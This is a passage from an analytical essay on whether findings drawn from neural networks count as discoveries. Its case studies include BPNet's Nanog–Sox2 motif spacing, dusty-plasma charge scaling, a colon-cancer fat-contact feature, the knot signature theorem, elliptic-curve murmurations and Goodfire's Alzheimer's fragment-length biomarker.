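Researchers tested suggestions from the neural network BPNet in the laboratory. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained it on measurements from mouse embryonic stem cells. The network reads 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts where each of four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) will bind. On chromosomes the team had left out of training, the predicted positions of strong binding agreed with the measurements about as well as repeat experiments agreed with each other.

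The team first extracted the short DNA patterns, called motifs, that most affected the predictions. They then treated the network as a simulated laboratory. They placed one motif in random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, $h_A$. Next they added a second motif at a distance $d$ and recorded the new height, $h_{AB}(d)$. A ratio

$$\frac{h_{AB}(d)}{h_A} > 1$$

means that, according to the network, the second motif helps the protein bind to the first.

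For Nanog, the ratio rose and fell as the distance to a neighbouring Nanog or Sox2 motif increased. Other analyses put the period at about 10.5 letters, the length of one full turn of the DNA helix, so Nanog seems to bind best when the motifs lie on the same side of the molecule. A Sox2 motif also raised the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif had no effect on the predicted binding of Sox2.

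Avsec and colleagues next looked for the periodic pattern outside the network's predictions. Nanog motifs in the mouse genome tended to lie at multiples of about 10.5 letters from each other, and measured binding was stronger at the preferred distances. This was a reanalysis of existing data, including the network's training data. It showed that the periodicity was not an artifact of the network, but it did not show that spacing affects binding.

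For the intervention, the team chose a region of chromosome 10 that contained both a Sox2 and a Nanog motif. They used CRISPR to change two letters of the Sox2 motif in some cells and two letters of the Nanog motif in others, and measured binding in three separately derived cell lines for each change. Breaking the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 from that site and also reduced Nanog binding across the region. Breaking the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding there and nearby but left Sox2 binding unchanged. BPNet had predicted all of these effects, even though its training data, which included chromosome 10, contained neither of the edited sequences.

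The edits confirmed that, in this region, Nanog depends on the Sox2 motif and Sox2 does not depend on the Nanog motif. They did not confirm the 10.5-letter rule, because they did not move either motif. The paper's heading for this experiment, that CRISPR validates the motif "syntax" between Nanog and Sox2, is therefore too broad. According to the paper's coordinates, the two edited motifs also start 122 letters apart, whereas the predicted interaction was strongest within 35 letters. Testing one region also cannot confirm the claim that one-way dependence is common across the genome.

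One could test the spacing rule directly by inserting extra letters between two nearby motifs. Five letters are about half a turn of the helix, so adding them would put the motifs on opposite sides and should weaken binding. Adding ten or eleven would bring the motifs back to the same side, and binding should largely recover even though they were farther apart. If only distance mattered, binding would fall steadily instead. Ann Hochschild and Mark Ptashne used this logic in 1986 to study a protein from a bacterial virus. *Histone modifications regulate pioneer transcription factor cooperativity* reports a similar step, in which shifting a Sox2 site by five letters made Sox2 bind much less well to DNA that already carried Oct4.

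Delos Santos, Duttke and colleagues (2022), in *MEPP*, later found the Nanog pattern without a neural network, using a different set of Nanog measurements. They lined up DNA sequences on their Nanog motifs and calculated, for each position around the motif, how strongly the presence of another motif correlated with Nanog binding. They found that Sox2 motifs had a period of about 10 letters. This independently supports the correlation, but it is another reanalysis, so the causal claim remains untested.

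The result is new mainly in linking this periodicity to Nanog. Julia Zeitlinger, one of the senior researchers on BPNet, said in Scientific Computing World's *artificial intelligence deciphers genetic instructions* that experiments had long suggested such periodicity sometimes exists. But Nanog "had not been a suspect", and the team had not been looking for the pattern.

### Building what a network suggests

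Researchers can also test rules of this kind by building new DNA from them. *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* did this in fruit flies with enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch on genes in particular cells. The researchers started with 500 random letters and inserted sites for three activating proteins a few letters apart, following their network's predictions. In living flies, the resulting enhancer was active in the intended type of brain cell. Adding nearby sites for repressor proteins abolished the activity, although the activator sites were intact. A 49-letter piece containing the three activator sites worked as well as the full sequence. These experiments confirm that the three sites are sufficient for activity and that repressors can override them. They don't show that the exact spacing is necessary, since a second design with wider gaps also worked.

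In *Nature* in December 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues reported using networks that predict antibiotic activity to identify the parts of molecules responsible for high predicted activity. They found a class of compounds that reduced drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* infections in mice. The experiments confirmed that these compounds kill bacteria, but did not establish that the networks had identified why.

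In 2026, laboratory evidence supported BPNet's way of finding motifs on a much larger scale. JASPAR is a public database of the DNA patterns that transcription factors recognise. For *JASPAR 2026*, its curators trained a separate BPNet model on each of many human datasets, extracted the influential motifs and checked them against evidence from test-tube experiments. This produced 353 motif patterns for 240 transcription factors. It is good evidence that the method recovers real binding preferences, but it doesn't cover spacing or cooperation between proteins. The check also favours rediscovery, because a real motif could fail if no existing experiment had picked it up.

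### When the network is the measuring instrument

Duede's comparison with a dream doesn't fit every case, because sometimes the network supplies the measurements that a claim rests on. This happened in a study of dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. For *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023; final version in PNAS, 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues floated between 9 and 18 microscopic particles above an electrode in thin argon gas.

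Each particle carries a negative charge, so the particles repel one another. But ions stream down past them at more than two kilometres per second and leave a positively charged wake below each one, which attracts its neighbours. As a result, the force of one particle on another need not equal the force in the other direction. The team recorded the particles' positions 200 times a second and trained three small networks together, one for each term on the right of

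$$\mathbf a_i = \sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}\,\hat{\boldsymbol\rho}_{ij} + \mathbf f^{\,\text{env}}_i - \gamma_i \mathbf v_i$$

Here $\mathbf a_i$ and $\mathbf v_i$ are the horizontal acceleration and velocity of particle $i$. The term $f_{ij}$ is the force from particle $j$ divided by the mass of $i$, and $\hat{\boldsymbol\rho}_{ij}$ is its direction. The term $\mathbf f^{\,\text{env}}_i$ represents the push from the surrounding plasma, and $\gamma_i$ sets the drag from the gas. Together the networks accounted for more than 99% of the variation in acceleration.

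Errors in different terms could cancel and leave an accurate total, so Yu and colleagues checked the terms by estimating each particle's mass in two ways, from the forces between particles and from the drag, which depends on a particle's size. The two estimates agreed with each other and with the size of the particles under a microscope.

The surprising result concerned charge. Standard theory treats particles at the same height as small spheres at the same voltage, which makes charge proportional to diameter. Mass grows with the cube of diameter, so the theory predicts

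$$q \propto m^{p}, \qquad p = \tfrac13$$

The team inferred the charges by fitting a standard formula for electrical repulsion to the forces the network had learned. Across five experiments, the exponent $p$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. The theory predicts that a particle eight times as heavy as another has twice the charge, whereas an exponent of 0.80 implies more than five times the charge. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are an obvious possible explanation, but they should lower $p$ below one third, and Yu and colleagues say the cause remains unclear.

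The claim changed as the experiments accumulated. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, Yu, Burton and colleagues announced a new scaling law with a single exponent of 0.74. The later range of exponents suggests that 0.74 applied only under particular conditions.

The second surprise was that the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion, varied almost threefold between pairs and grew with particle size. Theorists usually assume it depends only on the plasma. This finding is less new than the charge result, because earlier experiments on vibrating particles had already reported that the screening length increases with size.

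The independent check confirmed the masses, and the experiments agreed with earlier theoretical predictions of unequal and attractive forces. Nobody measured the charges independently of the network, so the evidence for a departure from $p = 1/3$ depends on whether the network correctly separated the effects of size and height. This is difficult because heavier particles float lower, and the repulsion between a pair can more than double over a fifth of a millimetre of height. An error in the network's estimate of the height effect could make a difference in charge caused by height look like an effect of size.

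Yu and colleagues checked for this kind of error with a positive control. They simulated particles that obeyed $p = 1/3$, ran the same analysis and recovered the right masses and charges. So the method doesn't automatically produce a false exponent, at least in a plasma like the simulated one. A stronger test would measure the charges separately, for example by shaking single particles with a small alternating voltage and finding the frequency at which they respond most.

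Publicity has been less cautious than the paper. In Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), one of the physicists said, "We showed that we can use AI to discover new physics". In May 2026 the study won one of six annual prizes that PNAS gives for outstanding articles (Emory University, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*, 2026), but the prize reflects the judges' opinion of the work and is not a replication. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026), which cites the study, infers forces from simulated data, so it cannot test what real particles do. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the charge measurements yet.

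### A warning sign in colon cancer

In pathology, people can sometimes make the network's measurement themselves. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Ellery Wulczyn, David Steiner and colleagues trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of the disease. Familiar clinical features, such as how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores.

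To find out what else the scores reflected, the team grouped small patches of tissue using the internal representations of a second network, which was trained to judge whether images look alike. These groups explained 73–80% of the variation in the scores. The group with the strongest link to high risk showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. People who studied examples could pick out such patches with at least 87% accuracy.

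In a follow-up reported in 2023 by Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues, two pathologists learned to recognize the feature and looked for it, without using a network, in slides from 258 patients treated in Italy. They found it in 120. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature died at about 1.55 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). Where the feature was widespread, the ratio was 1.87. In 90% of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether it was widespread.

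This study confirmed that people can recognise the feature and that it is associated with shorter survival in a second group of patients. The lower end of the interval is consistent with a small effect. The study was also not fully independent, because several members of the original team took part. Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, provide some outside support. In 2021 they described a similar sign in colon cancer (tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells at the tumour's edge) and linked it to worse survival.

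None of these studies intervened in the disease, so they don't show that contact with fat makes a tumour more dangerous. An aggressive tumour may be more likely to reach the surrounding fat. Laboratory work suggests that fat cells can feed colon cancer cells, which makes a causal role plausible. A doctor can estimate a patient's risk without knowing which explanation is right, but a researcher hoping to treat the cancer by stopping fat cells from feeding it needs to know. The Italian study also didn't test whether patients live longer when doctors use the score to choose treatment, which would take a clinical trial.

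## Could the finding have been reached without the model?

After seeing examples, the two pathologists who looked for the colon-cancer feature didn't need the network, but they might not have discovered the feature on their own. To judge how much a finding depended on a model, researchers can ask whether anyone could in principle have reached it without the model, whether a simpler method would have shown it in the same data, and whether people would soon have found it anyway.

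Without the model, people could in principle have reached almost any finding that they can state and check. Someone with no data could have guessed that tumour cells next to fat are a bad sign. We therefore learn very little from answering yes to this question, and the other two comparisons matter more.

Researchers can run a simpler method for comparison, as Kendiukhov did with the baselines that beat Geneformer's attention scores. When the claim concerns an extracted finding, whether the simpler method would have led them to that finding matters more than how accurately it predicts. A network may predict better than a regression even though the regression's coefficients would have pointed researchers to the same quantity.

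### How long would others have taken?

Nobody can rerun history without the model, so any estimate of when others would have found something has to rely on how discoveries usually happen. The sociologist Robert Merton studied "multiples", cases in which scientists make the same discovery independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he suggested that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He cited a list of about 150 multiples that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. In a 1961 paper quoted by *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones that need explaining are those made only once. His examples included Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries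 remained unknown after his death until others made them again.

In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton explains a discovery made only once as a forestalled multiple, meaning that others would have made it independently if somebody had not made it first. On this view, someone else would have reached Darwin's theory if he had not, and Alfred Russel Wallace very nearly got there first. The claim is hard to refute because any solitary discovery can count as a forestalled multiple. Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiples show only that independent discovery is possible, not how often it happens.

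Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier reference, and treated these as equivalent discoveries. They concluded that breakthroughs tend to be made independently more than once. Their measure is indirect, because two papers can replace the same reference without containing the same discovery.

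Merton's idea becomes simple arithmetic if we assume that others would find a result at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year. If $T$ is the time they would take, then

$$P(T>t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{average of } T = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the model brings the finding forward by five years on average. There is an 18% chance that someone else would have found it within a year, and a 14% chance that nobody would have found it within ten.

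The rate probably varies between findings. Li and colleagues report that the number of independent discoveries has a long-tailed distribution, which doesn't fit a single constant rate. Suppose half of a model's findings have a rate of 0.38 per year and the other half 0.02. The average rate is still 0.2, but the average waits are 2.6 and 50 years, so the model brings its findings forward by about 26 years on average. Around 95% of that gain comes from the half with the lower rate.

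A model could still be useful if all its findings could have been reached without it. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* quotes Merton's remark that a genius is an efficient source of insight, not a unique one. The same could be true of a model that produces hundreds of findings, each a few years before researchers would have reached it otherwise.

### A theorem about knots

Mathematics is a good place to try these comparisons because, as King notes, proof settles mathematical claims. Researchers can therefore ask what the network added without also having to ask whether the result is true.

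A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians classify knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is deformed without being cut. One invariant, the signature $\sigma$, is an even whole number that comes from algebra. Others are geometric. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, and the volume of that space is one such invariant.

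In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered connection between the algebraic and geometric invariants of knots. They used existing software to calculate invariants for about 2.7 million knots, then trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements of randomly sampled knots. The network was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% for chance, and was never wrong by more than 2.

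To find out which measurements the network relied on, the team calculated a score for each measurement $x_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the measure of the network's error that training minimises, and $\mathcal X$ is the set of knots. A high score means that a small change in the measurement changes the error a lot. The three measurements with the highest scores describe the parallelogram obtained by cutting open and flattening a torus that surrounds the knot. One side, $\lambda$, corresponds to a trip along the knot, and the other, $\mu$, to a trip around it. Because $\mu$ is a complex number, its real and imaginary parts count as two measurements. A new network given only these three measurements did as well as the original.

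The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a quantity they called the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \operatorname{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right) = \frac{\lambda\operatorname{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles, and the signature is roughly half the slope. For the knot 12a52, $\lambda$ is 27.72 and $\mu$ is $-1.28 + 0.51i$, which gives a slope of about $-18.6$. Half of that is $-9.3$, and the signature is $-8$. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope contained everything the network had learned from the measurements about the signature.

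The team first conjectured that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that every hyperbolic knot $K$ satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where $\text{vol}(K)$ is the volume. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. The team built about 36,000 unusual knots from repeating braids in order to break the conjecture, and some of them did. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, went on to prove that no bound proportional to volume can hold for every hyperbolic knot.

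The theorem that they finally proved adds another geometric quantity. There is a constant $c$ such that, for any hyperbolic knot $K$,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The injectivity radius $\text{inj}(K)$ is small if the space around the knot is very narrow somewhere away from the knot. The calculations show that $c$ must be at least 0.234, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version that omits the injectivity radius and instead corrects the slope for certain short loops in the space.

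Earlier papers had defined quantities that resemble the natural slope, but none seems to have connected hyperbolic geometry with the signature, so the theorem appears to be new. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants*, a 2022 knot-theory paper, calls it perhaps the most impressive result so far from machine learning in the field.

### How much did the network add?

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Ernest Davis (2021) divided the knot project into eleven steps and found that only two used machine learning: testing whether the measurements predict the signature, and selecting three measurements. People chose the invariants, defined the slope, framed both conjectures and proved the theorem.

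Davis argues that deep learning works best with huge numbers of low-level inputs and very complicated relations, as in images. The knot problem had a dozen inputs, of which three mattered, and a simple approximate formula. He therefore thinks a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. He adds that everyone involved had an incentive to play up the role of AI, because AI had made the work famous.

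The topologists' account gives him some support. They say that machine learning led them to notice an unexpected relation between the signature and the real part of $\mu$, but they illustrate it with an ordinary scatter plot, and someone with a dozen measurements could draw such a plot for each one in an afternoon.

The team does not appear to have answered Davis directly. The closest thing to a reply is *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) by Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians on the project. He argues that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns, guessing where counterexamples might lie and choosing what to calculate next. Davis accepts that the experiments showed which conjectures deserved study but denies that a list of important features amounts to intuition, so their disagreement on this point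 is mostly about what counts as intuition.

One could also object that Davis is judging with hindsight. Before the experiment, nobody knew that three measurements would be enough or that the formula would be simple, so a flexible network was reasonable to try. This justifies using the network but doesn't show that it was necessary.

Later experiments suggest that a large network wasn't necessary. *KAN* (2024) introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of the single weight an ordinary network learns. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network with about 200 parameters predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for the original network, which had roughly 300,000. The paper also reports that a group at Georgia Tech then reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters. These small differences in accuracy may not mean much, because the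 slope formula scores 83.1% in *KAN* and 78% in the original paper.

These reruns show that a much simpler model can detect the relation in the data, but not that it would have led anyone to the theorem. The researchers already knew to predict the signature, and the formulas their method produced were either less accurate than the slope or far more complicated. They also searched, without choosing a target, for any relation among 18 quantities. This search found three relations, all already known, and the researchers acknowledge that "we have not discovered anything new yet".

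Davis judges the other result in the same *Nature* paper differently. It concerns symmetric groups, which describe the ways of rearranging a set of objects. The network had to predict a short polynomial from a graph with up to 362,880 nodes. Attribution showed that one class of edges mattered more than the mathematicians had expected, which led them to a way of splitting the graph and then to a theorem. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have worked here, although he notes that the network's design relied on deep knowledge of the problem. So having the network probably made a substantial difference to this theorem but little difference to the paper's other one.

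### A plot nobody had drawn

Another mathematical finding began with a classifier that worked surprisingly well. An elliptic curve is a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation, such as $y^2 + y = x^3 - x$. Number theorists study its solutions in whole numbers and fractions. A curve has rank 0 if there are finitely many, and a higher rank indicates a larger infinite set. For each prime $p$, they also count the pairs $(x, y)$ for which the two sides leave the same remainder on division by $p$. If there are $N_p$ such pairs, then for all but a few primes

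$$a_p = p - N_p$$

The example curve has 16 solutions for $p = 11$, so $a_{11} = -5$.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 using the first 500 values of $a_p$ for each curve. It was right more than 97% of the time. Several experts pointed out that it might only be detecting whether the rank was odd or even, which number theorists could already read from a sign attached to each curve. With Alexey Pozdnyakov, the three then tested ranks 0 and 2, which are both even. *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the classifier separated them with 99.6% accuracy.

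To see what distinguished the curves, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the $a_p$ values that varies most from curve to curve. When they restricted the data to curves of ranks 0 and 1 with similar conductors (a conductor is a whole number that measures a curve's complexity), the weights rose and fell in a smooth wave as $p$ increased. This suggested that the typical value of $a_p$ might depend on $p$ in a regular way. So they took all the curves of one rank in a range of conductors, averaged $a_p$ over them for each prime, and plotted the averages. The averages formed an oscillating pattern that they named murmurations, after the shifting flocks of starlings.

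*Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups curves with conductors from 200 to 400 so that those in each group share all their $a_p$ values. This gives 256 groups of even rank and 190 of odd rank.

| Prime $p$ | Average $a_p$, even rank | Average $a_p$, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

The average for odd-rank curves is well above zero at 53. Number theorists generally expect curves of higher rank to have more solutions, and therefore lower values of $a_p$, which might suggest that the odd-rank averages would stay below zero. The team also plotted curves with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 20,000 to 40,000, and scaled the plots to the same width. The peaks were in the same places, although the three sets had no curves in common.

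Anyone with a table of $a_p$ values who can calculate an average can draw the plot. According to He and colleagues, experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that people could have spotted murmurations in the data that Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had in the 1950s. They used early computers to study how a curve's rank relates to its solution counts, and this work led to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. More elaborate machine learning might have made the pattern harder to see. Saliency methods and convolutional networks detect it, but well-known quantities called Mestre-Nagao sums dominate their output.

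Mathematicians have since proved part of what the plots suggest. According to *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025), Nina Zubrilina's *Murmurations* (2023) proved the existence and some properties of murmurations for a large class of modular forms, which are functions closely linked to elliptic curves. Martin also lists other families of objects where researchers have found the pattern. The original observation about elliptic curves still lacks a proof. Yang-Hui He's November 2026 survey, *Calabi-Yau at 50*, describes it as the first conjecture raised with AI's help that remains open and that serious number theorists are still working on. New papers continue to appear, including *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026).

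For murmurations, the two useful comparisons give different answers. A simpler method, averaging, would have shown the pattern. But the data had existed for some sixty years and nobody had noticed it. If others would have found it at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of such a long wait would have been $e^{-12}$, or about six in a million, so the true rate must have been much lower for most of that time. It may have risen recently, because large public databases of curves made such experiments easier, so we can't assume that the discovery would have taken another sixty years.

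Number theorists were used to following one curve across many primes, and they seem to have lacked a reason to average over many similar curves. The classifier's success gave the team a reason to look at the data differently, which was a real contribution even though the plot doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Novelty or credit?

One can argue that none of this affects whether a finding is new. Nobody knew the knot theorem before 2021, and the later success of a 60-parameter network doesn't change that. Difficulty is not part of Boden's definition of historical novelty. Patent law also treats novelty and non-obviousness to a skilled person as separate requirements. On this view, comparing the model with simpler methods only helps us judge how much credit the model deserves.

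If a simple plot of public data shows a pattern, many people have had the chance to see it, and one of them may have recorded it where a literature search would miss it. Easy findings are therefore less likely to be new, and a literature search that finds no precedent leaves more doubt about them. An easy finding can still be new, as murmurations were, so ease of discovery is a reason to search harder rather than proof that a precedent exists.

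Whether a routine method would have found a pattern in existing data seems to bear directly on credit, but it is only evidence about whether the pattern is new. Every pattern in a dataset is already there in some sense, and if patterns that a routine method would have found didn't count as new, murmurations would not count as a discovery either.

Credit still matters for practical reasons. A laboratory deciding whether to train a large model needs to know whether a regression would be enough. People can also credit a model with a change that was already under way, as with some shifts in Go that began before AlphaGo.

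Yang-Hui He and other researchers half-jokingly proposed a test that mixes these issues. The Birch Test requires an AI discovery to be automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. In his view, no major conjecture raised by AI has passed. Murmurations fail because people steered the process, and the knot result fails because its discoverers could prove it themselves. Requiring automation is a fair way to judge the machine's share of the work, but it seems odd to mark a finding down for having a proof, which is the best evidence that it is true.

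### What a paper should compare

A paper that credits a model with a finding should give readers enough information to judge what the model added:

- The results of plain statistics on the same data, such as a plot of each input against the outcome and a linear regression, with a judgement of whether they would have pointed to the same quantity.
- The size of the smallest model that does about as well. Outsiders supplied this figure for the knot network more than two years after publication.
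- The accuracy of the extracted quantity by itself, which Davies and colleagues did report for the slope.
- The number of targets, inputs and features that the researchers tried without success. Davis asked for this in the case of the symmetric groups, because it would show how much searching the network had saved.
- The steps that people carried out, including the choice of what to predict.
- How long the data had been available, who else was working on the question, and which similar quantities earlier papers had defined. This gives at least a rough basis for guessing how soon others would have found the result.

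The comparison should now also include a general-purpose AI system with access to statistical software. FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level problems with exact numerical answers. Yang-Hui He reports that the best public models scored close to zero on its hardest tier in April 2025, and that one had reached about 90% by the summer of 2026. Such a system might well find something like the natural slope if given the table of invariants. Researchers would need to run this test before they publish, because a system trained after publication may have read the answer. They could run a similar test with colleagues who don't know the result, giving one group the data and another the data plus the trained model, and recording which group finds the pattern first.

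## Is the fragment-length marker for Alzheimer's disease a discovery?

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison for a medical claim that Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, announced on 28 January 2026. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente reported that the lengths of DNA fragments in blood help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They got the idea by inspecting Pleiades, a network that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA. On its web page *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks.

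### DNA fragments in the blood

When cells die, some of their DNA enters the blood, where it is called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds round small spools of protein called nucleosomes. About 147 letters of DNA wrap round the core of each spool, and about 20 more link it to the next. Enzymes cut most easily between the spools, so the most common fragment in blood is about 167 letters long, as *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026) explains. Different types of cell pack their DNA differently, so fragment lengths give some information about which cells died and what state they were in. For example, DNA from tumours tends to be in shorter fragments, and cancer researchers have used this for years.

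Cell-free DNA also carries methyl groups, chemical tags whose pattern differs between cell types. Most earlier work on blood DNA in Alzheimer's disease concerned this methylation. Methylation and fragment length are not entirely separate signals, because fragments with little methylation are generally shorter.

### From the network to eleven measurements

Prima Mente trained the largest version of Pleiades, which has 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion symbols, each standing for a letter of DNA or a methyl group. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, July 2025) reports using the model to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. For Alzheimer's, the company had blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis. It kept only DNA fragments from regions of the genome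 where methylation differs between relevant cell types. Pleiades turned each fragment into a list of numbers, and a second network combined these lists, first within each region and then across regions, to make one prediction per person.

Goodfire first used probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately but its position in the genome less well. To find out which of these signals the diagnosis depended on, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and calculated how strongly each feature influenced the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to be the main signal.

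They also mapped how the network represents different lengths and found a U-shaped curve with distinctive points near 147 and 167 letters. This adds little, because fragments of those lengths are common in blood, and a network that learns to predict fragments would benefit from representing them carefully whether or not they matter in Alzheimer's. The paper also describes the curve inconsistently, with a minimum of curvature at 167 letters in the results section and a peak there in the discussion.

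The team then distilled Pleiades into a simpler model. For each of 354 regions, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully round a nucleosome core, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person. They resampled the 81 people 100 times, each time selecting the measurements that best separated patients from controls, and kept the 11 selected at least 90 times. A logistic regression on those 11 measurements then replaced Pleiades.

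Before fitting the regression, the team replaced each measurement with its rank among the 354 regions of the same person, to reduce differences between batches of samples. If all of a patient's fragments were five letters shorter than normal, every region's average would fall by five and the ranking would stay the same. So the measures of average length can't show that patients have shorter fragments overall, only that some regions have short or long fragments compared with the rest of that person's DNA. The nine features inside Pleiades responded to the lengths of individual fragments, so the regression tests a related but slightly different claim.

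### What an AUROC of 0.78 means

Goodfire tested the regression on 25 people from another group of participants, called OPTIMA. It reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of patients a test catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive result moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simpler meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control:

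$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\mathbf 1[s_i > t_j]$$

Here $s_i$ are the scores of the $n_1$ patients and $t_j$ those of the $n_0$ controls. The bracket is 1 if the patient's score is higher, 0 if it is lower, and a half if the scores tie. If three patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two controls score 0.5 and 0.2, the patient scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect test gives 1.

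| Measurements in the regression | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the sample had only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, the AUROC was based on 156 pairs, each matching a patient with someone who didn't have the disease. Moving a single patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08.

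The interval for fragment length lies entirely above 0.5, which is reasonable evidence that these measurements carry some information about who in the group had the disease. A classifier that guessed at random would score 0.78 or higher on 12 patients and 13 controls only about once in a hundred tries.

Goodfire also claims that fragment length generalises better than the older kinds of marker, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. The two scores could still differ, because both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by large amounts in opposite directions at once, so the comparison needs an interval for the difference. The difference is 0.23, and if the errors in the two scores were independent, the intervals in the table would imply a 95% interval for it from about −0.09 to 0.55. That range includes both zero and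 a very large advantage for fragment length.

The errors are probably not independent, since both regressions scored the same 25 people. A correlation of about 0.5 between them would be enough to push the interval above zero. Goodfire could check this by resampling the 25 people many times and calculating the difference between the two scores each time, but it gives only the separate intervals. With 100 people, the same gap of 0.23 would probably be clear even if the errors were independent.

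The claim that methylation and cell types add to the fragment signal has even less support. It depends on a rise in score from 0.78 to 0.84, and the team tried six combinations of measurements on the same people, so the highest score is probably somewhat too high.

The comparison also doesn't show methylation at its best. In *Artificial Intelligence and Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiling*, Bahado-Singh, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2022) reported AUROCs of 0.949 to 0.998 for detecting Alzheimer's from methylation in what they called an independent test group. Goodfire cites this study but did not rerun the published classifiers. Instead, Goodfire put methylation averages and similar summaries through its own selection procedure. The earlier scores may well have been too high to hold up on new patients, but a score of 0.55 for one summary of methylation doesn't establish that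 methylation in general fails on them.

### A conference abstract from 2020

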